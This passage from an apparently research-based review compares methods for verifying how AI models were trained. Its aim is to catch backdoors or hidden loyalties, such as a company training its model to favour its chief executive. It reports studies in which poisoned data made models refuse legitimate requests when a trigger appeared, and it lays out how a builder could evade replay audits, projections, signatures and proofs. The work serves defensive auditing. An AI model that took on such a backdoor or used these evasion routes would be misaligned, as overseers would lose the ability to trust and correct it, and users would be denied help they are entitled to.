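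Choi and colleagues acknowledge in both the preprint and the conference version that the method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it can't yet find inserted backdoors. For the conference version, they removed the preprint's statement that replay can detect even small amounts of added data. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition came to roughly 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the study Banerjee and Aarne cite would total 250,000 tokens at a thousand tokens each, a hundredth as much.

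A builder could also make very small direct edits to the weights, or misreport its settings, for instance by using a lower learning rate than it reported in a tampered segment so that the weights don't move suspiciously far. Shavit's original problem included verifying the settings, but proof-of-training-data covers only the data.

### Later attempts to catch small additions

Su and colleagues also tried their targeted tampering with Qwen3-4B against the memorisation test alone. The strongest tampering that would still pass the test worked 86% of the time, as often as with no check, whereas their replay-based comparison of gradients stopped every attempt.

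Replay seems unavoidable, then, and most later proposals try to reduce the computation it needs or make it more exact. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for backdoors. Their auditor replays single steps during training and recomputes only the model's last layers, which in some cases took a third as long as the original step. To test this, the researchers planted backdoors that made four small language models refuse legitimate requests or comply with harmful ones, while the trainer claimed to have used clean data. In three of the models, replaying the final layer alone revealed the tampering once about 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned. In the fourth, detection required either 50% poisoned examples or a replay of several more layers.

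The result is encouraging for a hard problem, but a builder with a large dataset could plant far fewer than one example in ten. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the auditor needed the same hardware as the trainer. Seddik and colleagues tested fine-tuning but not pretraining or reinforcement learning.

Exact replay would make thinly spread additions easier to catch, because any difference would count as evidence. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) designed an audit of this kind for companies that pay others to fine-tune their models. They replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit. The provider seals its records before the auditor randomly picks which steps to replay. The threats they list include undeclared data and manipulated randomness, though they didn't test every threat. The audit doesn't cover harmful data that the provider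 has declared.

Experiments by Xia and colleagues give another reason not to choose segments only by how far the weights moved. They used that signal, together with sudden changes in loss, to pick out unusual steps. This method flagged 9 of 15 steps in which the provider had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which the provider had skipped the update.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compared the memorisation approach with their own system, which records every training step and replays about 1% of them. They too found that the memorisation approach could not reliably detect added data. Their system caught nearly all additions that earlier research on poisoning suggests are large enough to matter.

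### Why reinforcement learning doesn't fit

In reinforcement learning, the model's answers don't exist before the run, so the builder can't hash them to make a seed. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to this case and leave it to future work. A builder could still commit to the prompts (the questions the model will answer) and derive their order from a seed. But it could then generate many answers to each prompt and keep only those that favour its chief executive, or change the answers' scores.

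*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) examines whether an auditor can tell from a finished model which prompts it was trained on. Prompts that the model could answer well before training tend to leave a weak trace, because the model learns little from them.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on answers generated by untrusted outside machines. Each machine commits to the computations behind its answers, and a verifier can check an answer up to 100 times faster than the machine generated it. The system pays for valid work and penalises invalid work, so an operator who can't predict which answers will be checked has a reason to compute them all honestly. These checks protect the organiser of the training from dishonest operators, but an outsider who distrusts the organiser would need to run them independently.

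The scores often come from another AI system, called a reward model. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a way to prove that a score came from the specific reward model the provider had committed to, without revealing the model's weights. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. At 50 seconds each, proving a million scores one after another would take about 19 months, so for now the method suits spot checks better than entire training runs. Liao and colleagues don't claim that the proofs show the reward model is unbiased or aligned. A company could commit to a reward model that gives higher scores to answers favouring its chief executive, and every proof would still be valid.

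## Training Witnesses: a signed record of every training step

Replay catches undeclared data more reliably than checks that need less computation, but saving the weights for every step is impractical. Liu and Sharma avoid this with Witnesses, a system that replays about one step in a hundred during the run, on the trainer's machine, while the weights are still in memory. For every step, it adds a signed entry to a record, which the verifier checks afterwards without repeating any training.

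Training Witnesses is designed for researchers, who can post their signed runs on a public leaderboard so that others can trust the results. A builder hiding a loyalty in an AI has far more resources and far more to gain from cheating than most researchers do.

### How one update enters the record

Before each training step, the program fingerprints the inputs. It multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers to get a much shorter list, then hashes that list. It also hashes the batch and the optimizer state (the running averages of past gradients). After the trainer runs the step, the program fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.

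The program then decides whether to replay the step. It hashes the new entry together with the previous one and some secret material, converts the hash to a number between 0 and 1, and replays the step if that number is 0.01 or less. The trainer therefore has to commit to a result before finding out whether the program will check it.

To replay a step, the program restores the old weights and optimizer state and runs the declared training code on the declared batch. A fingerprint covering the new weights and the whole optimizer state must match the trainer's. The program also picks one weight at random, compares the trainer's value with the replayed one, and records both. Because the replay uses the same hardware, an honestly reported step should give exactly the same bits, so the program doesn't need the loose tolerance that undermined proof-of-learning.

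Finally, the program adds a hash of the previous entry and signs the new one with a key it uses only once. The verifier later checks the signatures, confirms that each step began where the last one ended, and looks for the finished model's fingerprint in the record. These checks can run on one ordinary processor core.

### Why a change to a few weights shows up

The multiplication is called a projection. For each row of weights, it produces a few weighted sums. Suppose a row has three weights and the program keeps two sums:

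$$w_1 + 2w_2 + 3w_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_1 + 3w_2 + 2w_3$$

Changing one weight changes both sums, and changing two weights can leave at most one sum the same. For example, raising $w_1$ by 0.02 and lowering $w_2$ by 0.01 keeps the first sum the same but lowers the second by 0.01. To keep both sums the same, a cheat has to change all three weights, for instance by lowering $w_1$ by 0.05 and raising the other two by 0.01 each.

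In general, if the program keeps $l$ sums per row, a change that leaves them all the same must alter at least $l+1$ weights in any row it touches. Liu and Sharma prove that this almost certainly holds when the multipliers come from random directions. Comparing one random weight would almost never expose a change to only a handful of weights, but the projection forces a cheat to change more of them, so the comparison is more likely to catch it.

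### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a record contains at least $k$ false steps. Liu and Sharma prove that the verifier will accept it with a probability of at most

$$\left(1 - p\,\frac{g}{N}\right)^k$$

plus a negligible chance that someone breaks the hashes or signatures. Here $p$ is the probability of replaying a step, $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights that a change can affect without altering the projection. A second part of the theorem says that a model from outside the recorded run has only a negligible chance of passing as its result, which supports the origin claim.

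Training on undeclared data usually changes nearly every weight, so replaying a step that used such data would almost certainly expose it. If a fraction $p$ of steps is replayed, the chance that $k$ false steps all escape detection is therefore about $(1-p)^k$, as in proof-of-learning. With 1% of steps replayed, the program would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 299.

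The guarantee is much weaker against changes designed to escape the projection. If a model has 2 billion weights and the program keeps 20 sums per row, then $g$ is 21. Even after a million false steps, the theorem only limits the verifier's chance of accepting the record to 99.99%. Changing 21 weights at a time may not achieve much, but the theorem doesn't rule it out, so evidence of protection has to come from experiments.

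The formula also depends on the number of false steps, regardless of how much poisoned data each contains. If a builder hid 250 poisoned documents in 250 different steps, the program would catch the tampering about 92% of the time. If the builder fitted them all into one step with a large batch, the program would catch it 1% of the time. It isn't clear that a single step could plant a loyalty that would last through the rest of training. Liu and Sharma didn't test this, because they spread their test attacks evenly over the run.

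The verifier also has to register every run in advance and count abandoned runs as failures. Otherwise, a builder could keep restarting training until the replays missed every false step. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take about 100 full training runs. But by the formula above, a run with 100 ordinary false steps goes undetected 37% of the time, so the builder would need fewer than three attempts on average.

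### Tests and overhead

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. They replaced, added and removed training sequences, and the detection rates matched the theory almost exactly.

They also tried to defeat the projection, whose multipliers are visible in the record. They took an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters and used an optimizer to edit its finished weights. The goal was to change the model's predictions on a few chosen texts as much as possible while preserving its predictions on ordinary text and keeping the projection the same to within about one part in 100,000. In one version, they allowed only changes that the projection should in theory miss. The fingerprint still detected every altered model they reported. Keeping the projection steady also made it harder to change the predictions on the chosen texts without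 damaging the others. This is good evidence that the most obvious attack fails, but it comes from one small model, and a determined builder could try many other methods.

The overhead is fairly low. With 1% of steps replayed, training the 2.02-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia H100 GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. Most of the extra time goes into writing the record and copying the optimizer state out of the GPU in case a replay needs it. Frontier runs use many thousands of GPUs, so it's uncertain whether these figures would hold at that scale.

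### Asking whether a text was used

Outsiders can also use the record to check whether the builder trained on a particular text (a membership query) or did not (an exclusion query). The program stores a short hash of every run of, say, 32 consecutive tokens in each batch, and anyone with a copy of a passage can hash it the same way and search for it. The leaderboard stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a passage the program stored but may wrongly report others as present, which is the safer kind of error for an exclusion query.

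According to Liu and Sharma, the system supports both queries when the training data is public, but only membership queries when the builder publishes just the weights. The owner of an exam, for example, can still check that its questions aren't in the record, but can't tell what the other hashes stand for.

A search for tampering has to rule out any data the builder didn't declare, including texts the searcher has never seen, such as the essays praising the chief executive. Even if a draft of them leaked, the company could change one token in every 32 and none of the hashes would match. If the declared data is public, the verifier can instead hash all of it and compare the hashes with the record batch by batch. Any batch that doesn't match contains something undeclared.

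A loyalty could still enter through the starting weights. Training Witnesses accepts any starting weights so that it can cover fine-tuning, and Liu and Sharma assume that a verifier who inspected those weights could spot a large amount of undeclared information. That seems optimistic for a hidden loyalty. To rule this out, the builder would need records going back to random weights, as with proof-of-learning.

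A builder could also tamper with the model's values through the training code. The program measures the code's size, which stops a builder from packing a whole dataset into it. But the verifier may see only a hash of the code, and a short rule that rewards praise for the chief executive would pass every replay. To catch such a rule, the verifier has to read the code as well as the data.

### Can the builder forge the signatures?

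All of these guarantees depend on a program that runs on the builder's own machine. If the builder extracted the program's signing secrets, it could train on anything, write entries for clean batches and report that every replay had matched. The verifier doesn't repeat any steps, so it couldn't detect this.

Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy out its code or alter it without invalidating the record. They protect the program with white-box cryptography, which scrambles code to keep its secrets hidden even from someone who can read and change everything in the program's memory.

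This kind of protection has a poor record. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 contest in which designers submitted 97 programs, each hiding a key for a widely used signature scheme. Attackers extracted every key within 35 hours. The 2024 WhibOx contest set the same task, and the winning attackers, most of whom worked for Germany's federal information security office, broke 46 entries. The contests limited the programs' size and running time, so Witnesses might take longer to break, but governments clearly employ people who are skilled at these attacks.

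AI is also making such attacks easier. Liu and Sharma asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce a false record that would pass, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They don't present this as a full security audit, and stronger models are now available. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs without their source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scrambling the code may not help much, because *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found that reasoning models could cope even with severe scrambling. A frontier company could also run its own best models on the signing program for months.

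A company with its own data centre might not even need the secrets. It controls the operating system and the drivers that pass work to the GPUs, so it could try to feed the program false results. Liu and Sharma assume instead that the trainer has only user-level control of the machine, which covers its scripts, data, memory and storage. The program also has to share a Python process with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their safeguards there as best-effort.

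Liu and Sharma's soundness proof assumes a different version, in which a zero-knowledge virtual machine (a system that can prove it ran a given program correctly) replaces the scrambled program. A builder would have to break the underlying cryptography to forge an entry in this version. It would probably be slower, since they chose the scrambled program for speed.

It would also need some additions to stop a hostile builder. If the proofs cover only light work such as hashing and signing, they can show that the program compared two results correctly, but not that the GPU computed those results correctly. Either the proofs would have to cover the replays too, or the verifier would have to run the replays. A zero-knowledge proof hides information from the verifier but not from whoever runs the program, so the builder could work out in advance whether a step's result would trigger a replay and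 tamper only when it wouldn't. The verifier could prevent this by supplying a new random number after each entry.

The practical version suits a research leaderboard, where cheating takes real effort and gains little. Only the version with proofs would be strong enough against a state or a frontier company, unless the signing program ran inside a chip the builder couldn't tamper with.

### Letting an auditor replay the last layers

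An auditor that replays training steps on its own machine doesn't have to trust a program running on the builder's machine. Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), the last-layer check by Seddik and colleagues, works this way. After each step, the trainer gives the auditor the new weights, the batch and the settings. The auditor replays the step and rejects it if the resulting last layers differ from the trainer's by more than a threshold based on repeated honest runs.

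Recomputing only the last layers saves work because training calculates gradients from the last layer backwards. The auditor must still run the batch through the whole model, but can stop the backward calculation after a few layers. Freezing the earlier layers doesn't affect the later layers' gradients in a single step, but it does over several steps, because the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay fixed. When Seddik and colleagues checked up to four steps at once, detection got worse.

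They also measured how much poisoned data an attacker would need. When a tenth of the examples in a batch were poisoned, the four models refused 16–56% of legitimate requests that contained the trigger. With a quarter poisoned, they refused 69–88%, but two of the models also refused about a third or more of the requests without the trigger, which users would soon notice. Making models comply with harmful requests was harder. Even with three-quarters of the batch poisoned, only three of the four complied more than 40% of the time.

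A trainer could also secretly run extra poisoned steps and report only one step. This made the tampering easier to detect, because with three hidden steps the last layer was more than three times as far from the auditor's version as after a single poisoned step.

PoTS is better suited than the practical version of Witnesses to cases where the builder can break software protections, but it requires the auditor to have full access to the data and weights. It also doesn't work well with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and usually leaves the last layer unchanged.

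More seriously, the auditor never checks the earlier layers. A builder could edit them directly and still pass, because the auditor starts the next check from the weights the builder hands over. Seddik and colleagues didn't test this attack. Checking every layer would prevent it, but would take as much computation as the training.

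## Zero-knowledge proofs of training, from small networks to a frontier blueprint

A verifier who replays training steps has to see some of the builder's data and weights, and one who relies on Witnesses has to trust a program on the builder's machine. A zero-knowledge proof of training would require neither. The builder would publish a fairly small file that anyone could check in seconds without learning anything about the data or the weights.

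### What the proof would establish

The builder publishes a commitment to its data and another to the finished weights. It then proves that running a stated training procedure on the committed data gives exactly the committed weights. *ZKBoost* (2026), which does this for models made of decision trees, sets out the requirements formally. An honest builder must be able to produce a valid proof, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that produces the model when trained on, and the proof must reveal nothing beyond the commitments.

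This would support the origin claim without the loose tolerance that undermined proof-of-learning. It would also support exclusion, as long as the stated procedure covers how the builder made the starting weights, which stay hidden from the verifier.

The builder could also look for a convenient random seed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained 1,000 small models on the same data with different seeds and compared them with a reference model. A builder free to choose among those seeds could flip up to 13.4% of the model's confident predictions, and each of the 1,000 models could have a valid proof. Tan and colleagues suggest proving instead that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one for its data, which makes the seed irrelevant. They tested this method on simple classifiers that have a single best solution,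 and it doesn't carry over easily to ordinary language models. Alternatively, the verifier could supply the seed, but retraining for every verifier would be too expensive, so all the verifiers would have to agree on one seed.

### Why training is harder to prove than a single answer

A language model produces each token of an answer by running its input through all its layers once, which is called a forward pass. Researchers can already prove forward passes of fairly large models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites zkLLM, which proves one for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a newer service for Google's Gemma 4 31B, but the service's announcement didn't say how long a proof takes.

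A training step includes a forward pass, a backward pass that computes the gradients, and an update to the weights. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, so a step requires roughly three times as much matrix multiplication, the most computationally intensive work, as the forward pass alone. A company can prove only the few answers a customer asks about, but a proof of training has to cover every step of the run, because a loyalty could have entered at any point.

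### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Proofs can be much quicker to check than the original computation because of a trick with random numbers. Suppose a builder says that multiplying two matrices gives a third:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

We can call the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, where the builder claims that $AB = C$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$, say $(1, 10)$, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Here $Br$ is $(65, 87)$, so $A(Br)$ is $(239, 543)$. $Cr$ is the same, so the claim passes. If the builder had changed the 50 in $C$ to 51, $Cr$ would have been $(239, 553)$ and the claim would have failed. A cheat could pass only by guessing $r$ or being very lucky.

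This test, Freivalds' algorithm, needs about $3n^2$ multiplications for matrices with $n$ rows and columns, compared with $n^3$ to redo the matrix multiplication. For $n = 16{,}384$, that is about 5,500 times fewer. Zero-knowledge systems mostly use a related but more elaborate method, the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about one random point. The builder answers using its commitments, so the verifier doesn't see the matrices.

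### Why rounding gets in the way

The trick requires exact arithmetic. $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are equal in theory, but a computer calculates them by adding different numbers in a different order. A GPU rounds intermediate results, so the two answers would usually differ slightly even if the builder was honest.

Proof systems avoid this by working in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, like the hours on a clock. Nothing is rounded, so the order of additions doesn't matter. But rounding then becomes hard to prove. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* notes that the techniques of its time could verify that 1.11 × 2.22 is 2.4642, but not that the result rounds to 2.46. Without rounding, the numbers get longer with every multiplication until they no longer fit in the field.

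Most later systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are fractions stored as whole numbers at a set scale. They handle rounding and other awkward functions with public tables of correct answers, and the builder proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table. This works but adds computation. The proof also covers a fixed-point version of the training, while the GPUs used slightly different arithmetic. Small differences grow during a run, so the weights the builder actually trained would not match those in the proof. To get a proof about its real model, the builder would have to do the real training in fixed-point arithmetic too.

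### How far the proofs have got

The first practical proofs of training covered simple models such as logistic regression, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). Sun and Zhang's *zkDL* (2023) then covered neural networks, and could prove a training step of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in under a second.

Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, can cover a whole training run with one small proof. After each step, the builder proves both that the step was correct and that the previous proof was valid, so the latest proof covers every step so far. The proof stays at 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run, but producing it is much slower. For an image classifier with 10 million weights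 and batches of 16 pictures, each step took 22 minutes to prove, though a later paper cites a figure of about 15. At those speeds, proving a run of 78,000 steps, the length Jia and colleagues used for their image classifiers, would take about 2.2 to 3.3 years.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, reached language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which updates only small matrices added to the model. Proving a step on a single example took 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 minutes to prepare commitments of 136 to 233 megabytes. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. Proving the fine-tuning of the slowest 13-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would therefore take about three months. That might be acceptable for an important model, and the proof would be useful because a small amount of fine-tuning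 may be enough to plant a loyalty. But it would not establish where the original weights came from.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) consider it impractical to prove the training steps of language models with current techniques. Despite its name, their system, *zkLLMPoT*, proves how a finished model performs on a test. The builder commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the builder proves what score the committed model gets on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the builder can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

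These times don't grow with the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the run. For the same reason, the proof can't support the origin or exclusion claims. An auditor could use it to test hidden weights for bad behaviour, but would face the same difficulty as the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's study, who could question models freely and still missed narrow loyalties.

### Proofs that tolerate rounding

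Other researchers have tried to make the proof system itself accept rounding. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) relaxed each check so that the two sides only have to agree within a small margin. Because the protocol takes many rounds, a cheat who starts with a large error can then try to shrink it a little in each one until it fits within the margin. Bitan and colleagues proved that this is unlikely to succeed if the original error is large compared with the margin.

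Their protocol checks a single sum. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extends the idea to computations made of many layers of additions and multiplications, and gives a zero-knowledge version. The verifier always accepts an honest result within a threshold $\Delta_0$ of the exact answer, and almost always rejects any result more than a larger threshold $\Delta$ away.

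With this, a builder could prove that its result is close to the exact one, without converting the model to fixed-point numbers or reproducing anyone's order of additions. The approach is still theoretical, and it would be hard to apply to training for at least two reasons. The precision that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the computation. A single training step of a large language model goes through hundreds of layers of arithmetic, forwards and backwards, and GPUs mostly train with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

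The other difficulty also affects proof-of-learning. Honest runs with the same data drift far apart, so closeness to the exact result shows little about a whole run, and the builder would have to prove each step separately. A dishonest builder could then make a change smaller than $\Delta$ at every step. The new work does put a proven limit on the size of each change, which proof-of-learning never had, but nobody has shown that the limit could be tight enough to stop someone from gradually steering the model.

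### A blueprint for frontier runs

The blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, published in June 2026, takes a different approach to both scale and rounding. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Under the blueprint, the builder records the whole run in a way that it can't change later, then proves only small, randomly chosen parts of it.

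Before training, the builder publishes

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(W_0)\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $R$ is the root of a Merkle tree, $W_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\|$ means joining values end to end. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including the model's architecture, the rule for updating the weights, the random seed and the order in which the chips add numbers. It stays private, and the auditor sees only its hash.

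The auditor then picks random examples from the committed data, and the builder runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This "genesis proof" shows that the published hash describes a program that runs. The builder can't prepare the proof in advance because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will choose.

During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the builder adds the hashes to a public chain. For a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, this means hashing about 35 gigabytes per step. The builder also keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes, so it can rerun a recent step if the auditor asks.

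With hashes alone, a builder could train a tampered model on most of its machines while recording hashes for a clean run that never produced the released weights. To prevent this, the auditor installs taps, which are passive devices on the cables between machines that hash everything passing through. A frontier model is too big for one machine, so the machines constantly exchange activations, gradients and pieces of the weights. If the software always does its work in the same order, the inputs of a step determine this traffic, and a record of a different run won't match the traffic.

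Nobody yet makes a suitable tap with an open design that other countries could inspect. As a stopgap, the blueprint allows network cards that sign their own hashes. The cards are easier to install, but a well-resourced builder might be able to tamper with their software.

### One challenge, step by step

Before the run, the auditor commits to a secret random number that determines which parts the builder has to prove. The auditor reveals the number only once the builder can no longer change the record, so the builder can't predict which parts will be skipped and tamper only there, as it might with Witnesses. If the builder keeps only 100 steps of weights, the auditor has to repeat this process for each short stretch of the run.

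If the number selects, for example, one matrix multiplication in one layer at step 40,000, the builder loads the weights from that step and reruns the calculation on its GPUs. It then feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a public checking program and produces a proof that the program accepted them.

The checking program recomputes only 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in the result of the multiplication. Each comes from multiplying one row of inputs by one column of weights. The program confirms that the row, the column and the result match the hashes in the record, then multiplies the row by the column, doing the arithmetic in the same order as the GPU, and checks that it gets the same number. If the result has also crossed the network, the program confirms that it matches the traffic that the tap hashed.

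The proof covers the GPU's real arithmetic, including the rounding. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, all of which are whole numbers that a finite field can represent. The program can therefore check the rounding rules directly, using about 90 basic equations for each multiplication and addition.

If at least 1% of the numbers in the result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 samples all miss them is at most $0.99^{4605}$, or about 1 in $10^{20}$. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such a challenge would take 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $12. Sampling every layer of a step in this way would take seven hours and cost $14,000. By their figures, checking every number in the step would take more than 170 years.

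### What they measured and what they estimated

All this would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run for a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the added cost comes from making training deterministic.

| Part of the scheme | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
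| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the chosen parts | about 0.33% | Estimate from an assumed proving speed |

Only the overhead of determinism was measured in a training experiment, which used a model almost 60 times smaller than the one in the estimate. That experiment also divided the work among GPUs in one fairly simple way. Frontier builders usually split individual layers across GPUs too, which could add another 6–10% to the time each step takes until somebody writes better software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that much of this extra work could overlap with other work. They also acknowledge that their proving speed may be optimistic.

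The blueprint improves on the earlier estimate of 500,000 times mostly by proving only a tiny sample of the run, which gives a weaker guarantee. It wouldn't make proving a whole run much faster.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible in about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029, and list 13 open problems. They consider the backward pass the biggest risk. When they wrote, nobody had proved one for a complete language model in a GPU's own arithmetic. Their first target is to do so for a model with a million parameters, some 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If that turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the scheme.

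### How much tampering could get through

The blueprint's first purpose is to enforce limits on computing power, and it should be good at that. A builder who exceeds a limit has to do something large, such as training on far more data than it declared. The auditor can open random positions in the training batches and check that the text there comes from the committed dataset. If the builder used $\alpha$ times the declared amount of data, the chance of catching it with $Q$ checks is

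$$1-\alpha^{-Q}$$

Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a builder who used ten times as much data as it declared, and 49 checks give the same chance if it used 10% more. Planting a loyalty may take much less undeclared data. By the same formula, catching one part in a million would take about 4.6 million checks. In a run on trillions of tokens, the 250 poisoned documents that Banerjee and Aarne mention would be an even smaller share. Each check takes little computation, but 4.6 million would involve nearly every step of the run, so the builder would have to be able to recreate the inputs to all of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't estimate the resources this would take.

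A builder could also edit the weights directly between two steps. If the auditor challenges 1,000 of a run's 100,000 steps, it has a 1% chance of picking a single false one. Even if it challenges that step, its samples might miss the edit. A large matrix in the 405-billion-parameter model has about 270 million weights. If the builder changed 2,700 of them, a sample of 4,605 would have about a 4.5% chance of including a changed one.

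Better coverage costs more. The 0.33% in the table covers the cost of more than 10,000 challenges, but only ten of them cover a full step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges would cost $7–14 million, and they expect that claims about anything subtler than computing power would need close to that level of checking. By their figures, the total overhead for an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty might be more like 9–24%, which may still be acceptable for a system with great authority.

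Even exact matching is complicated, because GPUs occasionally make random errors that go unnoticed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 of them, so a builder caught with one wrong number could plausibly blame the hardware. They list telling such errors apart from deliberate changes among their open problems.

### What the blueprint leaves out

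The blueprint covers only the pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for any one token. For these models, the builder would also have to record and prove which parts processed each token. The scheme doesn't yet cover runs that span several data centres, where there may be no single auditor who controls all the links, or traffic between GPUs inside one machine, which the taps can't capture.

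The most important omission for hidden loyalties is reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch an extension in which the builder commits to the random seeds used to generate the model's answers. Anyone with the seeds and the weights can work out the answers, so the builder couldn't replace them undetected with others that favour its chief executive. The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is right. If another model scores the answers, that model's training needs its own proof.

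The blueprint also doesn't yet prove where the starting weights came from. The builder commits to them, but the auditor sees only a hash, so the "random" starting point could be a model the builder had already trained. In proof-of-learning, the verifier could at least run a statistical test on the starting weights. In principle, a builder could prove that it generated the weights from a public seed, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as a possible upgrade.

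### Asking questions about hidden data

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could prove every step of a run, including post-training, the company that trained on essays devoted to its chief executive could still produce a valid proof. The auditor would never see the essays. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general limit with a weather report. Cryptography can guarantee that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

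The builder can also prove facts about its hidden data by running a test inside the proof and revealing only the result. The blueprint allows for such claims, for example that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the documents. But the test has to be a precise program, and nobody knows how to write one for "contains no hidden loyalty". Whether a document helps to create a loyalty may depend on the thousands of others the model learns from.

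Auditors and builders could still agree on classifiers to check the data for warning signs, such as unusual praise for the company's leaders. This would be better than taking the builder's word. The builder couldn't remove suspicious documents just before the check, because it would already have committed to the data. If researchers later discovered a new way of planting loyalties, auditors could ask for a new test of the same data, even years after the run, provided the builder had kept it.

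Computing time may not be the main obstacle. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden among a billion. An auditor would have to test about 12 million random documents for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditor used a classifier with about a billion parameters, a thousand machines could prove its results in about six days at the speeds Liang and colleagues measured for short texts.

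A more serious problem is that the builder in the blueprint commits to the classifier before training, so it can rewrite its documents until they pass. It would be better for the auditor to choose the classifier after the builder has committed to the data, as with the test texts in zkLLMPoT. But this helps only if some classifier can recognise the poisoned documents. In the Phantom Transfer attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the judge failed to do so even with information about how the poisoning worked.

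False alarms also make the count alone hard to interpret. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag about a million in a clean dataset of a billion. If it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, the total would rise to 1,000,250, an increase too small to detect with any sensible threshold. The builder could show the auditor the flagged documents and keep the rest hidden. In a sample of 12 million, the auditor would see about 12,000 harmless documents and three poisoned ones. A small team could read that many, but the company worded its essays so that no reader would notice their purpose.

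## Hardware attestation: AICert and confidential GPUs

Zero-knowledge proofs take so much computation because the verifier trusts none of the builder's machines. With hardware attestation, the verifier trusts a chip instead. The chip records what code and data a machine loaded, then signs the record with a key that only the chip holds. Witnesses also relies on signatures made on the builder's machine, but it hides its secrets in software that the builder can study.

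Hardware attestation avoids several problems with the earlier methods. The chip signs during the run, so nobody has to repeat the training, and rounding differences don't matter. The verifier sees only hashes, so the data can stay private. Attestation could also cover reinforcement learning, because the same machine can generate the model's answers, score them and train on them.

### AICert, from boot to certificate

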